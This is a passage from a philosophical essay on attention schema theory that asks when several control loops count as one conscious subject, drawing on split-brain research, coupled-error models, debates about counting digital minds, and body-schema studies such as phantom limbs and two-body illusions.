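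The reply also relies heavily on the word "attention", whose meaning is unclear. Graziano calls it a catchall term that arguably causes more confusion than clarity, and for much of his 2017 article he writes "enhanced processing" instead. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes attention as the ability to control limited computational resources flexibly, and adds that the link between biological and artificial attention is not always clear. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, describe attention in deep learning as dynamic control of the flow of information. The connections between artificial neurons set a fixed pattern of flow, and attention changes that pattern as the network runs.

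Attention in this last sense can run on a very small network. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* describes a homing network with 10,820 parameters that takes up 42.3 kilobytes. It includes a "spatial attention mechanism", a map that gives more weight to the most salient parts of an image. Reweighting an image isn't a control loop in itself, since it doesn't require a model of the reweighting. But an engineer could add a small model and a controller that used it, and it is hard to believe that this would create a subject.

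These definitions cause a second problem, because some of them put control *inside* attention. If attention is the control of resources, then *a* and *u* in the equations are the same thing, and there is no circuit between them to count. Even Graziano and Webb's broad sense of the word includes top-down control. *Conscious experience and emotion* reports a helpful distinction between the control of attention and its focus. For the loop rule to work, "attention" must mean the focus, or more exactly the current state of the competition, and the controller must be kept separate.

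This looseness could change the number of subjects counted. For example, part of a computer's operating system divides limited processor time among competing tasks. It keeps a simplified record of how much time each task has been getting and uses that record to decide which task goes next. On Lindsay's definition this looks like attention, and it comes with a model and a controller. The biased-competition account that Graziano prefers might exclude it because tasks in a queue are not signals that suppress one another, but that is a small difference on which to decide whether there is one subject or none.

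A defender could tighten the definition by requiring more of what human attention does. The competition would have to range across the senses, memory and thought, and the winners would have to receive deeper processing and gain influence over decisions. That would exclude the operating system and probably the agent that plays catch, whose attention only removes noise from nine pixels. But we could then learn less from the rule about anything unlike a human being. Graziano seems willing to accept some of this limitation, since he allows that a machine with processes merely akin to human attention might describe itself in its own way and never claim to be conscious as people understand it. Neuroscience cannot yet supply a precise test either. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* proposes a single computational model for spatial, feature-based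 and object-based attention, on the grounds that the field has lacked a unifying one.

The definition of attention is therefore strict enough to exclude factory robots, but not cheap machines that allocate their own processing. This loose definition could also change the count within a single brain, where signals compete at many stages. If just one of those stages had its own small model and controller, the definition would add a subject. Counting only the overall competition avoids this, but requires an account of when many local competitions, each with its own means of control, amount to a single process.

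## When do several control processes form one loop?

Graziano and his colleagues don't say when local competitions, each with its own means of control, belong to one loop. Their papers and the philosophical debate over the unity of consciousness do suggest five conditions worth testing. Perhaps two control processes form one loop when they have:

1. one competition, so that their signals draw on the same limited resources and a gain for one is a loss for the other;
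2. one schema, which tracks attention in both;
3. one controller, or at least one set of goals;
4. mutual causal influence;
5. binding, so that what each attends to ends up in one representation that the system can report.

The list of five criteria is a reconstruction. It includes competition, schema and controller because they are the parts of a loop. Binding comes from Graziano and Webb's idea that a report draws on a linked representation of self, attention and object. Mutual influence is the most tempting criterion, because the parts of a closed circuit already affect one another.

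Four arrangements help distinguish these conditions. In the first, signals compete for attention separately within vision and within hearing, and a single schema describes both competitions. In the second, a single attention process has two schemas, perhaps a fast one that predicts the next half-second and a slow one that follows drift over several minutes. In the third, one loop is nested in another. The small loop steers attention around the visual scene, while the larger loop divides attention among sights, sounds, memories and thoughts, and sets the small loop's goals. In the fourth, two complete loops are weakly connected, as when two people reading at the same table slightly distract each other by fidgeting.

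| Wiring | One competition | One schema | One controller | Mutual influence | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attention processes, one schema | No | Yes | Open | Yes | Open |
| Two schemas, one attention process | Yes | No | Open | Yes | Open |
| A loop nested in a larger one | In part | Open | In part | Yes | Open |
| Two weakly linked loops | No | No | No | Yes | No |

"Open" means the description doesn't settle the matter. Mutual influence holds in every row, including two readers at a table, so it can't be what makes several processes one loop. The other conditions distinguish between the wirings, though each has its own problems.

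### Sharing a schema, a report or a controller

A shared schema starts to join two control processes when its entries for them interact, for example when evidence that a voice has captured attention changes what the controller does about the page. If the schema has separate entries for vision and hearing that never affect each other, it satisfies the schema condition only trivially, because the brain simply has two schemas stored side by side. The table above assumes a schema whose entries interact.

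Two attention processes don't become one just because the schema depicts them as one. Graziano and colleagues do say that the brain models attention as a single thing, but the philosopher Susan Hurley argued against this kind of inference. She called her argument "just more content" and developed it from Bernard Williams's discussion of Descartes. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* explains it with a pencil. One mental state represents an object as a pencil and another represents it as red. Suppose we try to explain why the two belong to one perspective by adding a third state, which represents them as belonging together. The third state must then be unified with the other two, and representing unity doesn't give it any power to unify them. Similarly, if a schema that depicts vision and hearing as a single attention joins them, it does so through its effects on control.

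The same argument is a problem for the binding condition. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, defends a principle he calls closure. If a subject has an experience of A and an experience of B, and there is something it is like to have them together, then the subject has an experience of A-and-B. Under closure, unity implies a combined representation. The binding condition needs the converse, that a combined representation implies unity. This seems false, since a newspaper can combine two witnesses' accounts in one sentence without making them one witness.

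A failure of binding also doesn't show that there are two loops. Bayne describes three-year-olds who sort cards by colour and are then told to sort by animal. Most can state the new rule but keep sorting by the old one. In another experiment, adults pressed the correct key for a masked letter and immediately apologised for making a mistake. In both cases information reached one system and not another, yet nobody would count each person as two subjects. Bayne concludes that such failures are a good guide to disunity but not proof of it. It seems right to treat failures of binding the same way here. Binding can't be a requirement for a loop in any case, since a loop can exist in an animal that reports nothing.

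The controller condition looks stronger until one considers conflicting goals. Take the reader whose phone has lit up, and let *a* again be the percentage of attention on the phone. One controller wants *a* to be 0. A second controller, which is expecting a message, wants it to be 40. Each corrects half of the gap it sees:

u(t) = ½(0 − a(t)) + ½(40 − a(t)) = 20 − a(t)

Attention goes to 20 and stays there. A single controller with a goal of 20 would have sent the same signals, so nobody could tell from the reader's attention alone whether there was one controller or two. Ordinary people also often have conflicting goals without being two subjects. The condition is more plausible if it only requires something to settle the conflict, as the shared attention process does here.

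### Attention that belongs to someone

In *The Attending Mind* (2020), the philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings treats attention as a kind of mental prioritising that a subject directs, so wherever there is attention of this kind, there is a subject whose attention it is. This favours the controller condition, with the subject as the controller. Sebastian Watzl's *Structuring Mind* (2017) describes attention as the activity of regulating priorities, which orders the parts of a subject's mental life. For example, the voice may have priority over the page, and the page over an itch.

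Both accounts start with a subject and explain attention partly in terms of it, so using either to count subjects would be circular. But Watzl's ordering is useful even without the subject. We can ask whether the voice and the page belong to a single ordering, so that raising one lowers the other. For the two readers at a table, there is no answer to whether one person's novel has priority over the other's newspaper. If vision and hearing each had their own ranking, and nothing compared items across the two, there would be no answer for the voice and the page either.

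On the biased-competition account, the competition condition requires processes to compete for influence over the same memory, decisions and movement. Sharing a scarce resource isn't enough, since two speakers may compete for one microphone without forming one attention process. Local competitions in vision and hearing can form one process as long as their winners then compete with each other for that influence. Of the five conditions, this one does the most to explain why an ordinary brain has one overall attention process. But it concerns only attention, and a loop also includes a schema and a controller.

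### How much influence is enough?

A small calculation shows what is missing from the idea of mutual influence. Suppose that two loops each have an error to correct, x1 and x2, which measure how far each one's attention is from its goal. The equations are again an addition to the theory:

x1(t+1) = 0.5x1(t) + c·x2(t)

x2(t+1) = 0.5x2(t) + c·x1(t)

On its own, each loop halves its error at every step. The number *c* is the fraction of the other loop's error that spills over. Adding the two equations shows that the total error, x1 + x2, is multiplied by 0.5 + *c* at each step. Subtracting them shows that the difference, x1 − x2, is multiplied by 0.5 − *c*. These factors are 0.51 and 0.49 when *c* = 0.01, and 0.9 and 0.1 when *c* = 0.4.

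Let the first loop start with an error of 40 and the second with none.

| Step | x1 (c = 0.01) | x2 (c = 0.01) | x1 (c = 0.4) | x2 (c = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 16.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

In the weakly coupled pair, someone could predict the first loop almost perfectly while ignoring the second. In the strongly coupled pair, the two errors are nearly equal by step 3, and from then on one number is enough to describe both. Whether a pair behaves as one system depends on the size of *c*. A wiring diagram with a box for each loop and an arrow in each direction leaves this out, so it would be the same for both pairs.

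Loops that behave as one system may still control attention poorly. A loop working alone would have reduced an error of 40 to 2.5 by step 4, but the strongly coupled pair still has errors totalling 26. At c = 0.5 the shared error would never shrink, and above that it would grow.

The two errors can also move in opposite directions. If c is −0.4, the factors swap, so the total error nearly vanishes after a step or two while the difference lingers. One process then gains what the other loses, roughly as if the two were competing for a fixed supply of attention. These processes are as closely tied as the pair that moves in step.

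Strong coupling isn't enough, however, to make several control processes one loop. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase adjust to each other constantly, and their errors could easily fit the equations with a large *c*. But they are still two people, each with their own attention and schema. So we have to consider the route an influence takes and what it does when it arrives, as well as its strength.

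### Direct and indirect interaction

Elizabeth Schechter's test depends on whether processes affect each other directly or only through action and new sensory input. She developed it for split-brain patients, and *The Subject in Neuropsychology* traces its central idea to early research on them, in which the hemispheres seemed to interact through behaviour and sensation, much as two people do. Schechter illustrates the difference on The Brains Blog with a hairbrush. If I believe that my hairbrush is under the bed, I may look there and see it. My belief has then helped to cause a perception, but only indirectly, because I had to act and receive new sensory input. When seeing the brush leads me to believe that it is there, the perception causes the belief directly. Two people carrying a sofa affect each other only indirectly.

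In her replies to the philosopher Luke Roelofs, Schechter rejects both halves of the simple version of the test, which says that direct interaction makes one mind and indirect interaction makes two. Indirect interactions happen within a single mind all the time, as the hairbrush example shows, and direct ones might occur between different minds. She mentions Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined at the thalamus, a deep brain structure. There is some evidence that one twin can have a visual experience of what the other is looking at. Schechter thinks it possible that one girl's experience directly depends on the other's, but she says we can know that they are two thinkers without finding out whether it does.

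She asks whether states on the two sides can generally interact in the ways that make them the kinds of states they are. This includes whether perceptions on one side produce judgements on the other, since perceptions give rise to judgements. She also requires that each side would be complex enough to be a thinker if the other did not exist.

Schechter's test, though not written for control loops, adapts to them quite well. Two control processes would form one loop when the attention, schema and controller of each can perform their usual functions for the other. Evidence about attention in one would update the estimate that steers the other. This is a much stricter requirement than mutual influence. The term c·x2 in the equations might represent only electrical noise leaking between neighbouring circuits. Such a leak could closely couple two errors while neither schema contained any information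 about attention in the other process.

Roelofs points out that "action" in Schechter's definition must exclude mental actions such as focusing attention. Otherwise a controller that steered attention would be acting, and every loop would interact with itself only indirectly.

Schechter's second requirement helps count the loops when vision and hearing share one schema. Neither attention process is a complete loop by itself, because neither has its own schema. But either one, together with the shared schema, would be a complete loop if the other stopped. There are therefore two overlapping candidate loops, and whether they form one loop when both are running depends on whether the schema's entries interact. If the entries interact, evidence about hearing helps steer vision, and the two candidates form one loop. Otherwise, they are two loops that keep their records in the same place.

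Not everyone accepts that the route matters so much. Schechter's 2018 book describes cross-cueing, in which a split-brain patient's own movements carry information between the hemispheres. For example, a left finger might trace the letters C-A-T on the back of the right hand, where the other hemisphere can feel them. Adrian Downey argues that patients can learn cross-cueing as a skill, and that the body and surroundings then help to *constitute* a unified field of perception. On this view, control processes connected through the skin could still form a single loop.

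Hurley's work lends this some support, since she held that perception and action both depend on causal loops that run from sensory input to movement and back. Critics accuse her and the philosopher Alva Noë of confusing what causes experience with what constitutes it. *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?* replies that the critics overlook how far Hurley's case rests on dynamical explanation, which describes how a whole system changes over time. The coupled loops show the appeal of this kind of explanation, because when c = 0.4, anyone who leaves out the second loop will get the first one wrong. The sofa carriers show its limit, because anyone who leaves out one carrier will also get the other wrong, even though they are two people.

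Hurley was more cautious than this dispute suggests. According to *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, she spent the first chapter of *Consciousness in Action* (1998) warning against assuming that a mind shares the features of the causal processes that make it possible. A loop of causes doesn't by itself make one subject. In *Unity and Objectivity*, Hurley (1994) asks how to tell communication between separate units of consciousness from activity within one unit. She leaves open whether there is a single difference and whether every case has a right answer.

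Schechter's test seems better for counting loops of attention, because it separates the sofa carriers and Downey's proposal has trouble doing so. A word traced on the skin also carries very little information and arrives slowly, but these are differences of degree. If a channel through the skin carried as much information as a nerve tract, just as quickly, and kept one schema informed about attention on the other side, it would be hard to say why its route should still count against treating the two sides as one loop.

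### Loops inside loops

A single loop contains a great many smaller circuits that also look like loops. If a loop is made of a million neurons and we ignore any one of them, the rest almost certainly still include attention, a schema and a controller in a closed circuit. There are a million such circuits that leave out one neuron, and about half a trillion that leave out two.

In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter uses a problem of this kind to argue that consciousness isn't physical. We ordinarily think there is exactly one conscious being in your chair. Cutter argues that if physicalism is true, your brain is conscious, because an exact duplicate of it kept alive in a vat would be conscious. He applies the same reasoning to each "neuron-complement", which is all of your brain except one neuron. Physicalism therefore implies that there are many conscious beings in your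 chair, and Cutter would rather reject physicalism than accept that.

Similar puzzles about clouds and tables worry hardly anyone. Cutter thinks subjects are different because their number matters morally. If every neuron-complement has its own pain, a large person in pain contains vastly more sufferers than a small one, and we ought to help the large person first. He takes this as a reason to reject the higher count.

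The obvious defence of the loop rule is that all these circuits count as one because they control the same attention. Cutter has anticipated something like this defence. He says that for any brain event a physicalist identifies with a pain, there is a slightly smaller event that leaves out the movement of one particle and seems an equally good candidate for being a pain. The same problem arises for attention, because we can say that the circuits share one attention process only if we have already decided to ignore tiny differences in where that process begins and ends.

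Another defence is to count only the largest circuit that meets the conditions. This gives the right number, but it conflicts with a principle in Cutter's argument that exact duplicates are either both conscious or both not conscious. The largest circuit minus one neuron wouldn't count inside a complete brain, but an exact duplicate of it in a vat would. The defence also works only if the conditions are strict, because if mutual influence were enough, the largest circuit would include everyone in the room.

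Ignoring the tiny differences seems better. A loop and the same loop minus a neuron meet all five unity conditions, since they have the same competition, goals and reports, and very nearly the same parts. They are one process with a slightly vague edge, and we can help a person in pain without deciding exactly where that edge is. Cutter would object that this treats subjects too much like clouds, but his argument is a problem for every physicalist theory of consciousness, so it gives no special reason to reject a rule that counts loops.

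A nested loop is a harder case because it steers a different range of attention from the loop around it and may have its own schema. It helps to distinguish independent cognitive systems from subsystems, as Gottlieb and Fischer do, following Carls-Diamante. An independent system can produce its characteristic output alone, while a subsystem only contributes to it. The human visual cortex is a subsystem, since it would process nothing if it were removed from the brain. Octopus arms are harder to classify. They contain 350 million of the animal's 500 million neurons, and when the central brain sends a coarse command, the arm works out the fine details of the movement.

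If the small visual loop gets all its goals from the larger one, it is part of the larger loop, because it would soon stop doing anything useful if we cut the connection. But if it has a goal of its own, such as keeping attention on whatever moves, and a schema good enough to pursue that goal, it would keep working alone. This makes it a *candidate* for being a second loop, as each hemisphere with the rest of the body is a candidate for being a second thinker. Whether it is a second loop while the connection is intact still depends on how the two interact, and if we ignored this, we would count extra loops wherever the brain delegates a task.

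### Counts between one and two

Gottlieb and Fischer assume that there is always a fact about how many conscious subjects an animal contains. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson 2025) argues that there need not be such a fact. It defines a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another, though Schwitzgebel and Nelson expect their conclusion to hold for most other definitions too.

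Schwitzgebel and Nelson borrow their main case from Roelofs, in which two separate conscious brains are joined one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. Either the number of subjects never changes, or there were never any subjects, or the number changes suddenly at some particular connection, or it changes gradually. The first two answers appeal only to people with radical views. The third makes the difference between one subject and two depend on a single tiny connection. They conclude that the change is gradual, and that for part of the process the number is either indeterminate or not a whole number.

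The coupled loops are a simplified example of such a case. At c = 0.01, the difference between the two errors fades about 1.06 times as fast as the shared error. This ratio rises smoothly to 1.8 at c = 0.1, 3.4 at 0.2, 7 at 0.3 and 22 at 0.4. The only sharp line, at c = 0.5, separates working from failing, because there the pair can no longer correct its shared error. Brains are far from linear, so a real pair of loops might change more abruptly. Schwitzgebel and Nelson allow for sudden changes such as freezing, but point out that even freezing has intermediate stages when examined closely.

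Converting these ratios into a number of loops, such as 1.6 for a pair with c = 0.2, would be a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Nelson make a similar point about an imaginary AI system with a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on the ground, each with its own processor. The system might be one subject if its parts were densely connected and 201 if they were sparsely connected. Calling an intermediate version 101 subjects would wrongly suggest that it resembled 101 people. Describing how strongly each robot is connected to the rest would be more informative than any single number.

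Overlap creates a different problem. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two aliens whose brains share a little tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a motor. They seem to be two subjects. If they instead shared a million experiences and differed only in that one saw a green dot and the other a red dot, they would seem to be one slightly disunified subject. Between these extremes, experience A may be unified with B, and B with C, while A is not unified with C.

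Overlapping loops would be awkward for any counting rule. The relation *R* in Gottlieb and Fischer's mind-first strategy is supposed to sort mental states into separate groups, which it can do only if A and C belong together whenever both belong with B. Control processes could easily fail this condition. Vision might share one schema with hearing, and hearing might share another with touch, while nothing tracks both vision and touch. We would then have to either accept that hearing belongs to two loops or merge all three processes into one. Accepting overlap seems better, because merging would let a single weak link join any number of processes.

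Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject the common objection that we can't imagine being one and a half subjects. They reply that this would require imagining, from one unified point of view, what it is like not to have one, which is contradictory. The objection is even weaker on attention schema theory, because a partly merged pair could still have schemas that each depict a single owner. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that when such a system represents itself as one subject, the representation may be false, or neither definitely true nor definitely false.

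### Hardware or dependence

The examples so far assume that we can tell which physical parts belong to which loop. This is usually reasonable for a brain, because much the same circuits do the same jobs from one moment to the next. Computers often work differently. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers the clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that run large language models, which commonly interweave the computations for many separate chat responses. Suppose one of these computations would be conscious if it ran alone. Shiller describes two coherent views of what happens when many are interwoven. On the first, the cluster could contain many minds, and on the second, it could contain at most one. He sees no clear way to decide between them.

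The same question arises for a much simpler machine, a single processor that runs two copies of the loop that keeps a reader's attention off a phone. It updates the first copy's attention, schema and controller on odd clock ticks, and the second copy's on even ticks. The same circuits do the arithmetic for both copies, but no value in either copy depends on a value in the other. Someone who identifies loops by their hardware will probably count one loop here, while someone who traces which states depend on which will count two.

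In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) calls the property that this machine lacks "enbrainment". A system is enbrained to the degree that particular pieces of hardware perform particular parts of its algorithm, consistently over time and for that system alone. Human brains are fairly enbrained and ordinary computers are not. Shiller also distinguishes two forms of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised. In the systems-first form, we start with coherent systems and ask which of them have minds. In the patterns-first form, we look for the right pattern of relations and accept whatever physical parts realise it.

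Counting subjects by hardware can give too few or too many. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which asks what the individual would be if a language model had a mind, notes that one GPU can process many conversations in parallel and that several physical systems may each handle a stage of a single conversation. For this reason, it finds a patterns-first approach more promising. These cases show that, in machines people use every day, the processes that share hardware can differ from the processes that depend on one another. They do not show that a language model contains a loop of attention, schema and controller.

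Dependence is the natural choice for the loop rule, because the equations that define a loop specify only which states depend on which others. They would hold just as well if a different chip computed each line. Schechter's test also concerns how states affect one another. Copies that share a processor do compete somewhat, because each has to wait its turn, but the wait changes only *when* a copy takes its next step, not what the step is.

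If we rely on dependence, we may find loops everywhere. Shiller discusses the triviality objection, which holds that if we may group physical states however we like, almost any complicated object carries out almost any computation. The philosopher John Searle claimed that the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor. By the same reasoning, the wall would contain any number of control loops. Requiring enbrainment would exclude these loops, since the wall has no parts dedicated to being a schema or a controller. This requirement would also exclude both copies of the loop on the shared processor.

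A weaker requirement might be enough, namely that one could change each part of a loop by itself and the effects would travel round the circuit. An engineer can open the shared processor's memory and add ten points to the first copy's estimate of attention. The first copy's control signal then changes, followed by its attention and then its evidence, while the second copy continues as before. Nobody can do this to the wall, because its supposed schema is only a label for whatever the molecules happen to be doing, so there is nothing separate to adjust. This requirement allows two loops on one chip and one loop spread over many chips. It also lets us compare partly joined loops by changing an estimate in one and measuring how much the control signal in the other responds.

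## How are body schemas counted, and does the method carry over to attention?

Graziano modelled the attention schema on the body schema, which neurologists have discussed for more than a century, so a good method for counting body schemas might also work for attention schemas. The loop rule requires such a method because it distinguishes schemas by the attention they track and help to control, and the boundaries of an attention process are hard to find.

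It isn't obvious what "the" body schema is, though. In 2020 Graziano wrote mostly about an "arm schema", which holds information about the arm's joints, shape and inertia, and about how the arm might bump into the rest of the body. By the same reasoning, a hand could have a schema, and so could each finger. Someone who counts one schema for the whole body and someone who counts one for each finger may agree about everything that happens in the brain and differ only in how finely they divide the body schema.

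In *What is the body schema?*, de Vignemont, Pitron and Alsmith (2021) try to establish how finely the body should be divided into parts. They consider a body part to be whatever acts as a unit in movement, with joints such as the elbow marking its borders. They call these borders "fiat" boundaries because people draw them for a purpose, whereas skin is a closed surface that exists whether or not anyone draws it. New units can also form when someone learns a skill and separate joints come to move together. The number of part schemas could therefore change with practice, and nobody would think that anything important had been gained or lost.

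### One schema or several

In 1911, the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed two body schemas, an unconscious one for posture and balance and a conscious one for locating sensations on the skin (Vallar, 2024, *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body*).

De Vignemont (2009), in *Body schema and body image*, describes two main classifications that researchers have used since. The simpler one separates a body schema, which guides action, from a body image, which covers everything else people perceive, believe or feel about their bodies. The other keeps the schema but splits the image into a visual map of the body's parts and knowledge of their names and functions. Longo (2016) reviews six types of body representation. *The active self in autism*, a review of how autistic people represent their own bodies, reports that the field still has no universally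 accepted list of types.

Most of the evidence comes from double dissociations, in which one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse. De Vignemont's most convincing example involves two patients, JO and KE, who had a weak sense of touch. After a touch on the hand, each had to point to the spot either on the hand itself or on a map of the hand. JO could locate the touch only on the hand, and KE only on the map. This suggests that the brain locates a touch in at least two ways.

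It is hard to know where to stop with this method. Neurologists recognise more than thirty disorders of bodily awareness, and de Vignemont warns that giving each its own representation would lead to "an almost infinite list". Different abilities might also use the same representation. To rule that out for the body schema, a researcher would have to show that damage can impair it while sparing other body representations, and that it follows different principles from theirs. The same test would suit the attention schema, since Graziano proposes that a single schema guides attention, informs speech and helps people understand others. He could be right, but nobody has found attentional counterparts of the patients JO and KE, or shown that none exist.

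Even the schema for action may be more than one schema. De Vignemont and colleagues use "body schema" for a family of representations of the body that the motor system can use directly. They distinguish a *working* schema, which is centred on the hands and guides actions on the world, from a *protective* schema, which covers the whole body and keeps it from harm. The two differ in how they represent tools. People can use a fork with great precision, for example, but they feel no pain in it when it falls on the floor.

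Researchers also dispute whether the brain needs a global body schema. Touching your foot with one hand and your face with the other takes coordination, and a global schema may provide it by adjusting the local ones to fit together. But the body's parts are physically linked, so moving the shoulder also moves the hand and changes the feedback from it. Local schemas might therefore learn to cooperate without a global one. No sensory signal carries information about the body as a whole, either. De Vignemont and colleagues leave the question open, though their argument makes the global schema seem unnecessary.

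All these researchers are counting *kinds* of representation within one person. A floor plan and a wiring diagram are two kinds of plan, but they can describe the same house. Finding six kinds of body representation in a person is no evidence that the person has two body schemas in the sense that matters here, with each serving a different body or subject.

### When body, schema and control come apart

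Unusual bodies and experiences are a better test, because in them the body, its schema and the control of movement no longer match. The simplest example is a phantom limb, where an amputee still feels the missing arm. Graziano describes this as a model that remains after its arm is gone, so he counts one schema with a mistake in it.

A rare nerve disease can destroy all sense of touch and bodily position below the neck while leaving the brain able to control the muscles. With their eyes shut, these patients don't know where their limbs are. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher and the neurologist Jonathan Cole concluded that major parts of the body schema are missing in such a patient. De Vignemont disagrees, because the patients can learn to guide their limbs by sight, and after enough practice they can move and hold a conversation at the same time. One patient, G.L., pointed badly only when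 she couldn't see. On this view the schema is still there but relies more on vision, much as a blind person's relies more on touch and bodily position. That seems the better description for patients who have relearned to move. The two sides disagree about whether a patient has one schema or a damaged remnant of one, and neither proposes two.

Tools extend a person's reach of control without changing the body. In a 2009 experiment by Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues, people repeatedly used a long mechanical grabber and then reached for objects with the bare hand. They now moved as if their arm were longer, even when pointing to the tops of objects. They had never done that with the grabber, so the change was probably not just a habit tied to one movement. De Vignemont and colleagues conclude that the working schema had stretched to include the tool. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*,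 a review of how body models change with age, adds that a tool can alter the schema this way without the user feeling that it is part of them. Hats can have a similar effect. Graziano and Webb mention women used to wearing feathered hats who ducked low enough to spare the feathers.

Extra limbs come closer to a case of two schemas. Kim, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Supernumerary phantom limb in a patient with basal ganglia hemorrhage*, describe a 78-year-old man whose left side was weakened by bleeding deep in the right half of his brain. Two days later he began to feel a third arm growing from his left shoulder. He could wave it and grip with it at will, independently of his weak arm, and it felt as strong as his healthy right arm. When the doctors moved the weak arm for him, the phantom stayed where it was. A glove on the real hand didn't seem to cover the phantom one. The phantom hand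 was clumsy with chopsticks, which he said was because it was his non-dominant hand. He knew throughout that the arm wasn't real, and it faded after three weeks.

Kim and colleagues explain the phantom through the brain's copy of each command it sends to the muscles. The brain uses this copy to predict how a limb will move, and sensory feedback normally corrects the prediction. The bleeding had probably cut off the feedback, so the man felt the movement his brain predicted. On this explanation, he still had only one representation of his body, but sensory evidence no longer properly corrected it. If we count limb by limb, however, we could fairly say that he had two models of a left arm, one driven by commands and the other by what he could still see and feel.

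Counting by what the patient feels would give much stranger results. Kim and colleagues found 28 well-described cases of extra phantom limbs, including a woman whose number of phantom arms varied between three and five. It would be odd to say that she kept gaining and losing schemas, since one schema could have represented a changing number of arms. *Supernumerary Phantom Limb After Stroke in the Left Hemisphere* (Matsuyama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 64-year-old woman whose phantom arm began to improve only after she had recovered from spatial neglect, a disorder of attention. This hints that attention affects the body schema, though a single recovery can't show which change caused the other.

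Healthy people can feel an extra arm too. In *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm*, Guterstam, Petkova and Ehrsson (2011) placed a rubber right hand beside each participant's real one, with both in view. Participants came to feel that they had two right hands, and a physical threat to either produced a skin response. *Impact of supplementary sensory feedback on the control and embodiment*, a review of artificial extra limbs, reports a probabilistic explanation. When matching touches come from two nearby places, the brain keeps a single estimate of the hand's position with two peaks instead of choosing between them. This shows how one model could produce an experience of two hands. But two peaks in an estimate of where my keys are mean that they are in one place or the other, not that there are two sets, so something more is needed to explain why participants feel two hands.

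### Feeling that one has two bodies

The most direct evidence comes from illusions of owning two whole bodies. In *Duplication of the bodily self* (Guterstam, Larsson and colleagues, 2020), participants lay on a bed wearing video headsets and saw two identical bodies side by side when they looked down. An experimenter stroked the participant's real body while a ball in the video stroked both of the bodies they saw. Twenty people rated statements about having two bodies on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 1.4 when the strokes matched and −1.6 when the video lagged by a second.

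The participants may have been switching quickly between the two bodies. To test this, the researchers showed 30 people a saw sliding over the legs of one body and measured sweating as a sign of alarm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average response was 0.25 when both bodies matched the strokes. When only one did, it was 0.24 for a threat to that body and 0.13 for a threat to the other. Guterstam and colleagues reasoned that switching would halve the response when both bodies matched, since participants would own the threatened body only half the time. But a threat to a body that participants didn't own still produced a response of 0.13, so switching predicts an average of about 0.185, halfway between 0.24 and 0.13. The measured 0.25 still counts against switching, but less strongly than the researchers suggest.

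Making people feel they were in two places was harder. When the two bodies appeared in different rooms, participants owned both but had no clear sense of being in both. In a final experiment, the viewpoint jumped between two bodies every 20 seconds, and participants weakly agreed that they had been in two places at once. The researchers accept that these participants may only have been summing up a series of single experiences.

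Guterstam and colleagues describe the result in two ways. In one passage, they say the brain fuses its signals into "two coherent multisensory representations", which sounds like two schemas, or at least two partial schemas. In another, they say a single internal model allows for two bodies. The experiments don't show which description is right, because the participants lay still and had no control over either body. Letting participants move two bodies independently would be a better test. The researchers suggest trying this, and also testing whether limits on spatial attention restrict the illusion.

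Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information*, did add movement. Participants (40 in each of four experiments and 36 in a fifth) wore virtual-reality headsets. In the main conditions, they wobbled on a half-ball used for balance training and watched two virtual bodies wobble exactly as they did. They felt that both bodies were theirs and, in most versions, that their own body was in both places. But when asked to choose from numbered billiard balls to show where they themselves were, most chose only the point from which they were looking. The single viewpoint programmed into the display may partly explain their choice, although they were free to choose more than one ball.

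One set of movements drove both virtual bodies, so a single controller with a single schema would have been enough. Liang and colleagues present the effect as a preliminary model of heautoscopy, a rare condition in which patients see a double of themselves and may feel that they are in both bodies or be unsure which one they are in. They don't suggest that the patient or the participant has become two subjects.

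### Counting by the body

The researchers who studied these cases seem to start with a body that anyone can identify. A doctor can see that an amputee has one body and one remaining arm without knowing anything about schemas. Whatever the brain uses to represent that body counts as part of its schema, including the parts that are wrong. De Vignemont and colleagues come close to stating this method when they remark that the working and protective schemas "refer to the same body". If the researchers had instead counted what people feel, the woman with the changing phantoms would have been a problem.

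The simplest version of the method would be to count one schema per body. Without a body to compare against, it would be hard to tell one mistaken schema from two schemas. A phantom arm is a mistake only because there is a real body that the schema misrepresents.

Conjoined twins show that this version is too simple. Twins can share a trunk and a pair of legs but have two heads and two brains, with each brain moving the arm and leg on its own side. One continuous skin encloses them both, so if skin marks out a body, they have one body and should have one schema. But each brain needs a model of the limbs it moves, and if neither brain has access to the other's model, there are two schemas for one body. We could save the rule by saying that the twins have two overlapping bodies, each made of the parts that one brain can sense and move. This seems reasonable, but it means counting bodies partly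 by control.

Tools also complicate the method. The working schema follows whatever a person is acting with, so the "body" it serves includes the grabber only while the person is using it. The protective schema changes much less. De Vignemont and colleagues think it gives the brain a default picture of the biological body, which can reset the working schema when the person puts the tool down.

The body is therefore a less independent basis for counting schemas than it first appears, though it is still a good one. An anatomist could trace the nerves from each twin's brain to the muscles without measuring a schema. Limbs also remain when control of them fails, as with the engineer's weak arm, which was still his. The method needs something that can be identified without mentioning the schema and that preferably remains when control fails.

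### Looking for attention's body

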